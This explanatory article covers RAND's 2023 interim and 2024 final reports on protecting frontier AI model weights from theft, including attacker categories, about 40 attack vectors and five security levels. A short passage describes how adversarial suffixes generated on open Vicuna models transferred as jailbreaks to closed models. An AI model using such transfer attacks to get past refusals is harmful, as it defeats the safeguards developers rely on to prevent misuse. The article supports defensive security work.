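# Sella Nevo and RAND's 2023 Interim Report on Securing AI Model Weights

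## Before October 2023: how model weights became something to protect

"Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights: Interim Report" is a working paper about how attackers could steal the most advanced AI models and how the companies that build them could prevent this. RAND, an American non-profit that researches public policy, published it in October 2023. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny wrote the paper, which treated the theft of a model's weights as a matter of national security and listed about 40 ways an attacker could gain access to them. It was about ten pages long, and RAND followed it with a full-length final report in May 2024.

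Worry about stolen AI models was fairly new when the paper came out. Over the previous eighteen months, it had spread from an internet forum to the White House.

### What weights are

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections, each with a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. The final numbers are the model's weights. The RAND report also uses "weights" to include biases, a second kind of learned number. A frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, has so many weights that they take up terabytes of storage. Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", which held the weights of the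 company's Claude model.

Running a model requires its architecture and source code as well as its weights. The architecture is the network's structure before training, meaning the number of units and how they connect. The source code is the programs that train and run the model. Both are worth guarding, as are the training data, the text and images from which the model learned, but RAND's final report (2024) gave reasons for starting with the weights. An architecture contains so little information that an engineer could memorize it and leave with it, and many employees have to know it to do their jobs. Training data often come from the public web or commercial brokers, so the developer never had sole control of them. The weights are a large file, which makes a theft easier to notice or block, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file.

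Weights differ even more from research know-how, because they are a single digital object and a company can at least say where it keeps them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report that Nevo co-authored, points out that research know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

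Model weights are also expensive to produce. RAND's 2024 report cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, GPT-4's estimated training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Someone who stole the weights would still need computers to run the model, some skill in machine learning, and the architecture, part of which the weights may reveal. Nevo called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

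A developer cannot recover stolen weights, because the thief has a copy and can make more. Most of the developer's safeguards also stop working once the weights are stolen. Companies usually offer their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can run the model elsewhere, unobserved. A little further training can also remove the refusals that developers train into a model. Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist who had worked at Anthropic, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

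When Rodriguez objected that a stolen model soon goes out of date, Nevo partly agreed. He said the model's value fades in an economic race between countries, though it might still give the thief years of advantage. But if someone could use the model to do something terrible, a better one arriving a few months later doesn't reduce that danger.

### A forum post and a leak

Two years before that talk, on 2 May 2022, Ladish and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users take a strong interest in catastrophic risks. The post was about artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Ladish and Heim (2022) expected states to want it badly enough to send their best hackers after its developers. They argued that better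 security would ease the competitive pressure on developers and make it harder for reckless groups to catch up by stealing.

The post set no standard for weights in particular. It treated the whole organisation as the target, from developers' laptops and rented cloud servers to outside software, suppliers and staff who might be tricked. It recommended that laboratories build secure systems early, because security is hard to add later, and begin with basics such as up-to-date devices and strong multi-factor authentication. Ladish later recalled that in 2022 he and Ben Mann were Anthropic's entire security team, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen.

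In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anybody could download it; VentureBeat dates the leak to March. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a subcommittee on technology and the law, sent a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They wrote that a model like LLaMA, "once released to the public, will always be available to bad actors". They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, what safeguards it had put in place against wider distribution, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API.

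The senators acknowledged that open access helps outsiders find flaws and keeps a few large firms from dominating the field. But experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI.

The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence about security than its fame suggests, because nobody had to break in. Nevo told Rodriguez that Meta was giving the model "to pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and meant to release it openly anyway, and that, as far as he knew, one person with access had posted the files. Meta itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. RAND's final report correctly counts the leak as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It showed that no one can recall weights once they are out, and it gave the public an early demonstration of how easily a model's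 trained refusals can be removed. It did not show how well a company that was trying hard to protect its weights could keep a thief out.

### Promises, and then an order

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC. In the third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to employees whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats (people with legitimate access who steal the weights or help a thief), and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment.

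The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those. Read literally, it did not cover the weights of GPT-4 itself. The companies also did not say which attackers their defences should stop, so outsiders could not judge whether an environment was "appropriately secure". The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies had signed up by September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

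Anthropic went into more detail within days, in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), a post of 25 July. Its main proposal was two-party control, which works like a vault that opens only with two keys. No employee has standing access to the critical systems. Anyone who needs access must give a colleague a business reason, and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model. It also recommended two existing standards for secure software development, which together let an investigator trace a deployed model back to the company that made it. It said governments should work with AI developers much as they do with operators of critical infrastructure such as banks, and could begin by writing security requirements into their own purchasing contracts. Anthropic was still putting its own recommendations into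 practice when it published them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), in force from 19 September 2023, tied security to what a model can do. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, which required protection against opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate on their own. For those models, Anthropic committed to making theft unlikely for non-state attackers and very expensive for states. A footnote exempted about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state.

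In practice, ASL-3 meant storing the weights centrally, providing access through managed interfaces instead of direct downloads, using controls that require more than one person, and keeping a permanent in-house team to test the defences by attacking them. If a model reached the threshold before these measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

Anthropic had now said whom its security was supposed to keep out, which the White House commitments had not done. The idea came partly from RAND. The policy describes its security appendix as a preview "based on a forthcoming report" by Nevo, Lahav and others, and Anthropic developed the ASL-3 measures in consultation with them. RAND's work therefore influenced Anthropic's policy before any of it was public. Anthropic's commitments and RAND's later recommendations were not developed independently, so their similarity is poor evidence that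 either is right.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could also pose serious security risks, to report to the federal government on their weights. According to the text quoted by VentureBeat, they had to document "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them. The passage did not set a minimum level of protection.

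The duty lasted less than fifteen months. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, along with many of his predecessor's other orders, in *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025). In another order, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to look for anything done under "the revoked Executive Order 14110" that stood in the way of the new administration's policy.

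### Nevo, his co-authors and their funding

Nevo earlier worked at Google, where he helped develop machine-learning systems that forecast floods. Rodriguez and Harris credit this work with significantly reducing injuries and costs across Africa and Asia. He later became a senior information scientist at RAND and director of its Meselson Center, which aims to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. He has also written with Tessa Alexanian about how to follow up suspicious orders for synthetic genetic material.

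Nevo explained in 2024 that a centre concerned with germs was studying computer security because biology offered one of the most plausible routes to harm on a global scale, and AI was moving into biology quickly. Specialised models were already driving the state of the art. General models were close to giving useful advice on laboratory work, though he thought it unclear whether they yet made a real difference, and he admitted that his own background might bias him. If a model could one day help someone make a biological weapon, its developer's refusals and monitoring would protect the public only while the developer kept control of the weights.

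Dan Lahav, an AI researcher, worked at Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies him as the company's chief executive. The other three were at RAND. Jeff Alstott had worked on technology and national security in the White House and at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had directed IARPA and served in the Biden White House. Ajay Karpur, a researcher, was also an author of the final report.

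RAND's final report says that "gifts from RAND supporters" funded the work. The statement names no donors, although the report lists disclosing funding sources as one of the ways RAND protects its independence.

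## October 2023: what the interim report argued and found

The interim report's case for guarding model weights starts from what it takes to produce them. Nevo and his co-authors wrote that weights are the result of "many different costly and challenging prerequisites" (p. 3, quoted in Wasil, Smith and colleagues, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024). A developer has to pay for a great deal of computing power, collect and process training data, and improve the algorithms. Anyone who copies the finished weights gets the product of this work without doing it.

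The authors then argued that, in "some (though not all) cases", a thief could use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". VentureBeat's December 2023 article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, which quotes both Nevo and Lahav, summarizes the argument without this caveat. The caveat matters because a thief still needs suitable computers and the model's architecture. The authors concluded that a laboratory's security strategy should give weights "special attention".

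The national security argument depended on what future models would be able to do. Nevo told VentureBeat that this was his biggest concern, and gave the development of biological weapons as an example. Governments would want a model that could help develop such weapons or give one country an edge over its rivals. Some governments have far better hackers than any criminal group, so companies developing such models would have to plan for attacks by states. RAND's final report notes that discussions of commercial security often leave out state attackers.

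Wasil and colleagues illustrated this reasoning with a scenario. An American developer stops work on a very powerful model because the safeguards are not ready. A foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and runs the model without safeguards. Nobody can take the weights back, so the American government has few options. Wasil and colleagues concluded that the government should put most of its effort into preventing the theft.

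The page-three argument also appeared in official guidance a month before RAND's final report came out. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, written with other American agencies and those of four allied countries. Its conclusion calls weights "a particularly critical component to protect" and lists the same prerequisites in the same order as the interim report. The guidance does not cite RAND, but the wording is so close that its writers had probably read the interim report. They advised organisations to isolate the storage of weights "aggressively" and to require two people for access.

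Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* (2024) reported that the US Department of Defense had commissioned RAND's work. RAND's funding statement, which is the better source, mentions only gifts from its supporters.

### The cost of running a stolen model

RAND estimated in 2024 that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. These later figures illustrate the interim report's "tiny fraction" claim but were not part of its evidence.

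RAND's rule of thumb is that three words make about four tokens, so the training bill would buy at least 11.7 trillion words. A book of 100,000 words would cost about 67 cents to generate. A thief who had the model produce a billion tokens would spend about $5,000, or less than a hundredth of one per cent of the cost of training. (The final report also gives the running cost as "roughly $0.0065 per word". This must be a slip for a thousand words, since it is more than a thousand times the per-token price.)

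The sum leaves out the cost of the theft, which could be large for a state that spends months on an operation. It also doesn't explain why anyone would steal a model that customers can use cheaply through an API. A thief gains a copy that the developer can no longer monitor or switch off, and a state may gain a model that it could not have built. The figures do show that running costs would hardly deter anyone who already had the weights.

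### About 40 attack vectors

The interim report's main finding was a list of about 40 attack vectors, or methods that help an attacker reach, gain access to or copy out the weights. VentureBeat quotes the authors as calling them "meaningfully distinct". Metta, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, also describe what they call the working version of RAND's full report. They cite the interim report for this, which they consulted in December 2023.

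The examples in the two accounts range well beyond hacking in the usual sense:

- using passwords or other credentials that already belong to someone with access
- compromising the access control system, which decides who may open which files
- getting into a building and reaching the machines directly
- tampering with hardware or software before it reaches the developer
- infiltrating the organisation through people

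Lahav told VentureBeat that some of the methods were "information security classics", while others could be unique to the theft of AI weights. According to Metta and colleagues, a laboratory needs robust defences against all of them to be adequately secure. Even perfect encryption, for example, would not stop theft by an employee who is allowed to decrypt the weights.

The authors also insisted that the list was not theoretical. VentureBeat quotes them as writing that "there is empirical evidence showing that these attack vectors are actively executed", in some cases widely. This evidence concerns attacks on computer systems in general, so it shows that capable attackers can use these methods, but not that anyone had used them to steal a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

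The claim may have been too broad even for computer systems in general. Most of the 38 attack vectors listed in RAND's final report had a documented use in a real attack. The team also included some that experts considered new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. If the team chose the interim list the same way, a reader could not have checked every entry against a known case.

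The work drew on interviews with more than thirty experts. Metta and colleagues say the interviewees included national security specialists in cybersecurity and top security executives at frontier AI companies. Such people are useful sources because they know about attacks and weaknesses that never become public, but this also means outsiders have to take part of the evidence on trust.

The interviews also affect how much weight industry support for the paper deserves. Anthropic's Jason Clinton backed the paper's central concern in VentureBeat, and he is among the experts RAND thanks in the final report. His agreement shows that a practitioner found the threat credible, but he was not an independent reviewer.

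### The early five-level scheme

The authors proposed five security levels that a laboratory could use to track its progress, because it cannot work out from a list of attacks alone how much security is enough.

Metta and colleagues give the definition of Security Level 5, the highest level. A system at this level can "likely thwart" the attack vectors available to most of the high-priority, high-investment attacks by "the top cyber-capable state actors". The definition describes the attacker a system must withstand but doesn't specify the products or procedures needed. A system could meet it and still be breached, because "likely" allows for failure and "most" allows for some attacks that would succeed.

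Metta and colleagues list four measures for Level 5:

- People can access the weights only from inside a sensitive compartmented information facility, the kind of secure room in which governments handle classified material.
- The laboratory stores the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or other outside networks.
- It strictly vets every hardware component involved in handling the weights.
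- It regularly has skilled teams try to reach the weights and copy them out, to test the defences.

According to Metta and colleagues, the RAND team stressed that every laboratory working to advance the frontier should aim for Level 5, with defences that would probably stop most of the best attacks states could mount. This went well beyond Anthropic's promise a month earlier to make theft of its ASL-3 models very expensive for states.

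No company had an easy way to reach Level 5. Metta and colleagues add that doing so would almost certainly take extensive collaboration with national security agencies. The air gap is another difficulty, because AI companies earn money by letting customers use their models over the internet. RAND's final report acknowledges that this need for online availability puts "challenging constraints" on how far a company can isolate a commercial model. A laboratory could more easily keep a model at Level 5 before release than while millions of people were using it.

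The levels also gave people outside a company a way to talk about its security. Metta and colleagues imagined a company that had to reach Security Level 4 before any training run that could plausibly produce an ASL-3 model. After a test of its defences, the company would report that it still had to improve against attack vectors 8, 17 and 36. No company had made such a statement, but the example shows how the scheme could make promises like the White House commitments more specific.

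### Nevo's forecast

Nevo told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible that within two years" (by around the end of 2025) AI models would have significant importance for national security. He also said that, based on a reasonable, even conservative, extrapolation, the industry was "not on track to protecting these weights sufficiently" against the attackers who would want them in a few years.

Both predictions are rather vague. "Eminently plausible" is weaker than "likely", and Nevo gave no probability. He didn't say what a model would have to do to count as significant for national security, although his example of biological weapons gives some idea. The second prediction depends on the first, because security that suits today's models might be inadequate for more dangerous ones. Nevo said he was not worried about current models and praised the people working on the problem, but he "would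 not feel overly complacent".

VentureBeat's article gives some support to the second prediction. Clinton said the whole industry was short of qualified security engineers and specialists in AI security did not exist. Anthropic looked for the best general security engineers and expected them to learn quickly as new chips and computing clusters kept arriving. Clinton also had to protect the weights without slowing researchers who were eager to publish. At the time, Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion but employed only about 300 people.

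Clinton expected attackers to get better too. He thought that within a year or perhaps two, they would find software flaws so easily that organisations would have to install fixes every day. Many were used to installing them monthly, around "Patch Tuesday", when Microsoft releases its updates.

None of this measures how far behind the companies were. OpenAI, for instance, said in October 2023 that it was still investing in defences against insider threats and that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. An outsider could not tell from that whether its security would withstand an attack by a state. Nevo based his judgement on what he and his colleagues had learned from people in the industry and government, and on his expectation that models would improve faster than the security protecting them.

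### Objections from advocates of open models

Several people in the same VentureBeat article doubted that controlling weights was possible or desirable. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes an open-source framework for AI developers, said that anyone worried about leaks was "too late" because capable models were already free to download, people knew how to train more, and the open-source community was "catching up very quickly". That same week, the startup Mistral had released a new model by posting little more than a link to the file.

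Falcon was right about models that were already public. RAND's final report agrees that securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it. But Nevo was talking about models that did not yet exist, and Falcon's objection applies to those only if open models will soon match whatever the leading companies build. Even then, keeping the weights from thieves for a year would give governments and companies that year to prepare.

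Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, objected on different grounds. "The security usually comes from being open," he said. This is a well-established principle for software, because secrecy works only until someone finds out what you are doing, whereas anyone can inspect an open system and spot its flaws. It fits weights less well, because a developer who guards them is usually trying to keep an ability from people who would misuse it, and public inspection can't prevent that misuse.

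Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed to another difference. When open-source software such as an operating system goes wrong, it mostly harms the people who installed it. With open weights, the likely victims are people a user deliberately targets, for example with a deepfake scam.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explained this difference in more detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They agreed that openness had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. But users of an open model can remove its safeguards or train it to do new and dangerous things. Researchers need a lot of time to find its weaknesses, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. They concluded that some highly capable models of the near future might be too risky to release openly, "at least initially".

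The most careful challenge came from Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. They asked how much marginal risk open models pose, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models or older tools such as search engines. They found the evidence "quite limited" for many of the alleged dangers.

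Bommasani and colleagues' discussion of biological weapons is the most relevant to Nevo's example. Studies had claimed that language models could give dangerous instructions, but had not acknowledged that Wikipedia and the US National Academies published the same information. An attacker would still have to make the pathogen in a laboratory and release it, which takes expertise, equipment and practical experience. Bommasani and colleagues thought governments might do better to intervene at these later steps, for example by screening people who order synthetic genetic material. Nevo has also worked on that problem, and intervening at these steps is compatible with securing model weights.

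They found better evidence of harm from open image generators, which people had used to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. They also weighed the risks against benefits that restrictions would endanger. Open models spread control of the technology beyond a few companies and allow research that needs direct access to the weights. Their developers scored an average of 20 percentage points higher on a transparency index than developers of closed models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology recommended the brief to policymakers who discussed weights "like munitions rather than a medium".

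Bommasani and colleagues were writing about companies that choose to publish their weights, and their argument does not imply that a company should leave unpublished weights unguarded. But their question is also worth asking about theft. The added danger from a stolen model is whatever the thief can do with it but could not do with the best free model. In late 2023, nobody in the VentureBeat article argued that this difference was already catastrophic. Clinton agreed that the open models then available "do not pose the biggest risks that we're concerned about", and said that governments should therefore regulate frontier models first.

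The RAND team disagreed about how much to do before more evidence was available with Bommasani and colleagues, who wanted more research on marginal risk before governments restricted open models. The RAND team wanted companies to start improving security immediately, because the strongest defences would take years to build and a theft could not be undone. A government could reasonably accept both positions, since better security at a few companies would not stop anyone else from publishing a model.

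Metta and colleagues considered the objection that an attacker who wants to misuse a model can take an easier route than stealing it, because a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals, may be enough. They answered that access to one model's weights can help an attacker jailbreak others. Researchers had used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, to generate strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, stopped the models from refusing it. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, whose weights were secret.

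That answer supports caution about publishing weights, but it also means accepting that secrecy alone did not protect the closed models from misuse. The stronger reply is that a developer that discovers a jailbreak can change the model or close the attacker's account, while neither step would stop someone who had stolen the weights.

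## May 2024: how the interim work became the final report

RAND's newsletter of 30 May 2024, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*, announced the final report, "Securing AI Model Weights: Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models". Nevo said in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that the team had worked on it for more than a year.

| | Interim report, October 2023 | Final report, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
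| Authors | Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Alstott, Matheny | Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Bar-On, Bradley, Alstott |
| Length | about 10 pages | about 150 pages |
| Experts interviewed | more than 30 | 32 |
| Attack vectors | about 40 | 38, in nine categories |
| A system at Level 5 | would "likely thwart" most top-priority state attacks | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them |
| Who needs Level 5 | every laboratory at the frontier | depends on the model |

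Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley, both at RAND, joined as authors. Matheny moved to the acknowledgments, where his colleagues thank him for help with editing, reviewing and strategy. They also thank Lennart Heim, co-author of the 2022 forum post. Josh Wallin of the Center for New American Security, a think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND peer-reviewed the text. Four new appendices describe the attack vectors with real cases, set out the security measures in full, summarize them in a table and list the interview questions.

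RAND did not publish a reason for the change in Matheny's role or say which vectors, if any, it had merged or dropped. The difference between "about 40" and 38 may just be rounding.

The changes at Level 5 matter more. In the final report, RAND no longer asks every frontier laboratory to aim for it, because the right level depends on what a model can do, whether that threatens national security and whether attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere. RAND also weakened its claim about the protection Level 5 would provide, from "likely" to "could plausibly be claimed". It did not explain either change. Some of its experts thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, which would have made "likely" hard to defend.

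### The interviews and the list of attacks

RAND (2024) relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and another four had previously worked at one. Six were government specialists in national security, six came from the security industry and two were experts on insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31.) So more than half had worked at the kind of company that would have to carry out the recommendations. They knew what daily work on a model involves, but many also worked for employers that would bear the cost of any measure they supported.

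The interviewers asked which attacks AI companies were overlooking and which defences the experts would recommend after weighing the costs. They also asked whom else to interview, so the first experts may have influenced the choice of later ones. In July 2024 Nevo appeared on a panel, RAND's *AI Security* (2024), with Lisa Einstein of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Tara Michels of the NSA. The final report thanks Einstein and Michels for their advice, so, like Anthropic's Jason Clinton, they were not independent judges of the report.

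Every attack vector on the list had either a documented use in a real attack or the backing of experts. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code (4 vectors)
- using credentials that already exist (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- getting round the main security system, for example through a less protected copy (3)
- methods specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers (5)
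- reaching data or networks that are hard to reach, including air-gapped ones (3)
- physical access to equipment (7)
- attacks through suppliers (3)
- human intelligence, meaning the recruitment, pressuring or planting of people (5)

The first four categories cover most of what people usually call hacking but contain only 15 of the 38 vectors. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that security is "roughly a weakest link kind of game", so the other 23 matter just as much.

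### Five categories of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories by the resources behind them. The last two columns below count the scores the experts gave the 38 vectors.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Vectors scored above 1 | Vectors scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | one person with limited expertise, for several days | up to $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
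| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | one capable person, for several weeks | up to $10,000 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | up to $1 million | 29 | 2 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, for a year, with a state's resources | up to $10 million | 37 | 9 |
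| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | up to $1 billion | 38 | 20 |

OC3 covers both disgruntled researchers and criminal gangs. A researcher has far less money and skill than a gang, but starts with access to the company's systems. Nevo explained in Rodriguez and Harris's interview that a company must expect both to get past its first line of defence. The gang may do so with a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Many of the same defences work against both, at a similar cost.

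Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

### From a score to a security level

A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Each higher score adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The imagined target is an average technology company with only widely available defences. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. The scores therefore don't measure the chance that someone will steal the weights of a well-defended model.

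The team first asked experts for their own estimates, then showed them provisional scores and invited corrections, and finally brought experts together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

By these scores, attackers gain the most new methods between OC2 and OC3, where the number above 1 rises from 15 to 29. States mainly gain reliability. Only two vectors score 5 for OC3, but 20 do for OC5. Nine vectors are out of reach for everyone below OC4, and six of them involve physical access or human intelligence. (The text of the final report mentions eight such vectors in one place and "about a dozen" in another, but its table has nine.)

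RAND then defined five security levels to match the five categories and used the scores to sort defences into them. A defence against an attack vector starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Side-channel attacks, for instance, infer secrets from physical traces of a computer's work, such as its electricity use or the time a calculation takes. OC1, OC2 and OC3 score 1 for these attacks, OC4 scores 2 and OC5 scores 3. Defences against them therefore start at SL4, where a company must keep the machines that hold the weights away from untrusted devices, windows and thin shared walls. At SL5 it must also add noise and delays to outside connections, and ensure the time a model takes to compute an answer doesn't depend on the values of its weights.

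Small differences in opinion can change where the rule places a defence. Experts disagreed strongly about side-channel attacks, and if the OC3 score had been 2, the first of these defences would have gone in SL3.

A score of 1 also does not rule out a successful operation. Ten independent operations, each with a 10 per cent chance, would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the risk, but its sorting rule applies to one operation at a time. After further rounds of advice, the team adjusted the levels the rule had produced, partly because a company needs backup defences in case others fail.

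### What the levels demand

General security frameworks had been moving away from fixed levels and toward letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts this where a company mainly risks its own money. But it argues that companies and governments need a shared idea of what "secure" means when a theft could harm everyone else. It still describes its lists of measures as benchmarks for comparison, not as a standard companies must meet. Nevo counted 167 measures in all.

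The definitions become more cautious towards the higher levels. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, and one at SL3 can likely thwart criminal syndicates or insiders. Systems at SL2 and SL4 have to stop only most of the operations in their categories, and a system meets SL5 if someone could plausibly claim that it stops most of those in its category.

SL1 consists of ordinary precautions such as regular updates and multi-factor authentication. SL2 applies the industry's best practices everywhere but doesn't address insider threats.

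At SL3 nobody, including authorized staff, can simply open the weights file and copy it. The company keeps the weights in a few central places, and employees use them in one of three ways. They can run code that the security team has approved, run their own code on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work freely in an isolated room that they can't take the data out of. Under the benchmark, up to 100 people can use the second method, 50 can use the third and 20 can make copies. It also includes background checks, outside experts who test the defences with employee credentials, and two independent layers of security, each strong enough to hold if the other fails.

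Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98 per cent sure that each would never leak the weights. The chance that none of them will is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that each person decides independently and that the executive's 2 per cent doubt about each one is the actual chance of a leak. But Nevo said that hundreds of people had access even at the companies he thought took security most seriously.

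Limits on output could greatly slow the theft of a model. One of RAND's examples is a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take roughly 285 years to steal, and a compressed copy a quarter of the size would still take about 70. Another, much looser example allows each of up to 50 researchers a gigabyte a month. Together their accounts could release 600 gigabytes in a year, more than enough for the compressed copy. This second example shows why RAND tells companies to leave a wide margin when they set such limits.

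SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware, because a state may have flaws ready for any software the company uses. It requires four independent layers of security and about 100 security staff. SL5 requires eight layers. The number of layers doubles from level to level, and RAND gives no calculation behind this. Nevo's general explanation was that extra layers sharply reduce the chance that all of them fail, but an attacker with 50 or 100 zero-days may get through several.

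At SL5 the company trains its models on a completely isolated network, under armed guard, and nobody touches the system alone. It buys hardware only from suppliers vetted by a highly reliable source, such as the national security agencies. The early Level 5 required an air gap, but SL5 makes an exception for models in use. Their weights would sit in sealed devices that can answer requests but can't release the weights, though RAND knew of no such device.

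### What companies should do at once

RAND listed eight urgent measures. It thought companies could carry out most of them within about a year, and said they had not yet done so fully:

- write a security plan aimed at preventing the theft of weights
- gather all copies into a few systems with controlled access and monitoring
- reduce the number of people with access
- make it harder to copy weights through the tools that employees use
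- set up insider threat programmes
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside teams to test the defences as a real attacker would
- adopt confidential computing

Confidential computing is the hardest of these. Companies already encrypt data when storing and sending it, but normally have to decrypt it to use it. Confidential computing decrypts it only inside a protected part of the hardware, which runs approved code and never outputs the decrypted weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that experts supported this with "shocking consensus", but he warned that it was not a complete solution. It does not stop someone from imitating a model by studying its answers, and Nvidia's H100, then the only AI chip that supported it, was not designed to withstand physical attacks.

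He also wanted companies to give outside testers advantages that a state would have, such as employee passwords or a card that lets them declare one defence beaten, because few companies can afford a team as large as a state's. The company's own security team shouldn't know what the testers are doing, and the testers' pay should partly depend on success. If they get in, the company can't use the help they received as a reason to dismiss the result.

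None of this would be enough against OC5. RAND stated that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that carrying out all of SL5's measures would probably require help from the national security agencies. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on an interview with Nevo and Lahav, reported that the necessary measures could take five years. RAND gave that figure as an example rather than a calculated forecast, writing that developing and installing the measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". It advised starting soon, since companies might not begin this work unless someone asked them to.

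### Where the experts agreed, and what an average hides

The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary digital attacks, and their opinions on the measures for SL1 and SL2 were close. They also agreed that insiders were a serious danger and that nobody knew how well the AI-specific attacks would work.

They disagreed much more about state attackers. They argued about side-channel attacks and about whether attackers could have large numbers of zero-days available. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that nothing would stop an OC5 operation. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo rejected both extremes. He said that known attacks had already defeated standard industry defences, but that states had also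 failed to get some secrets they wanted.

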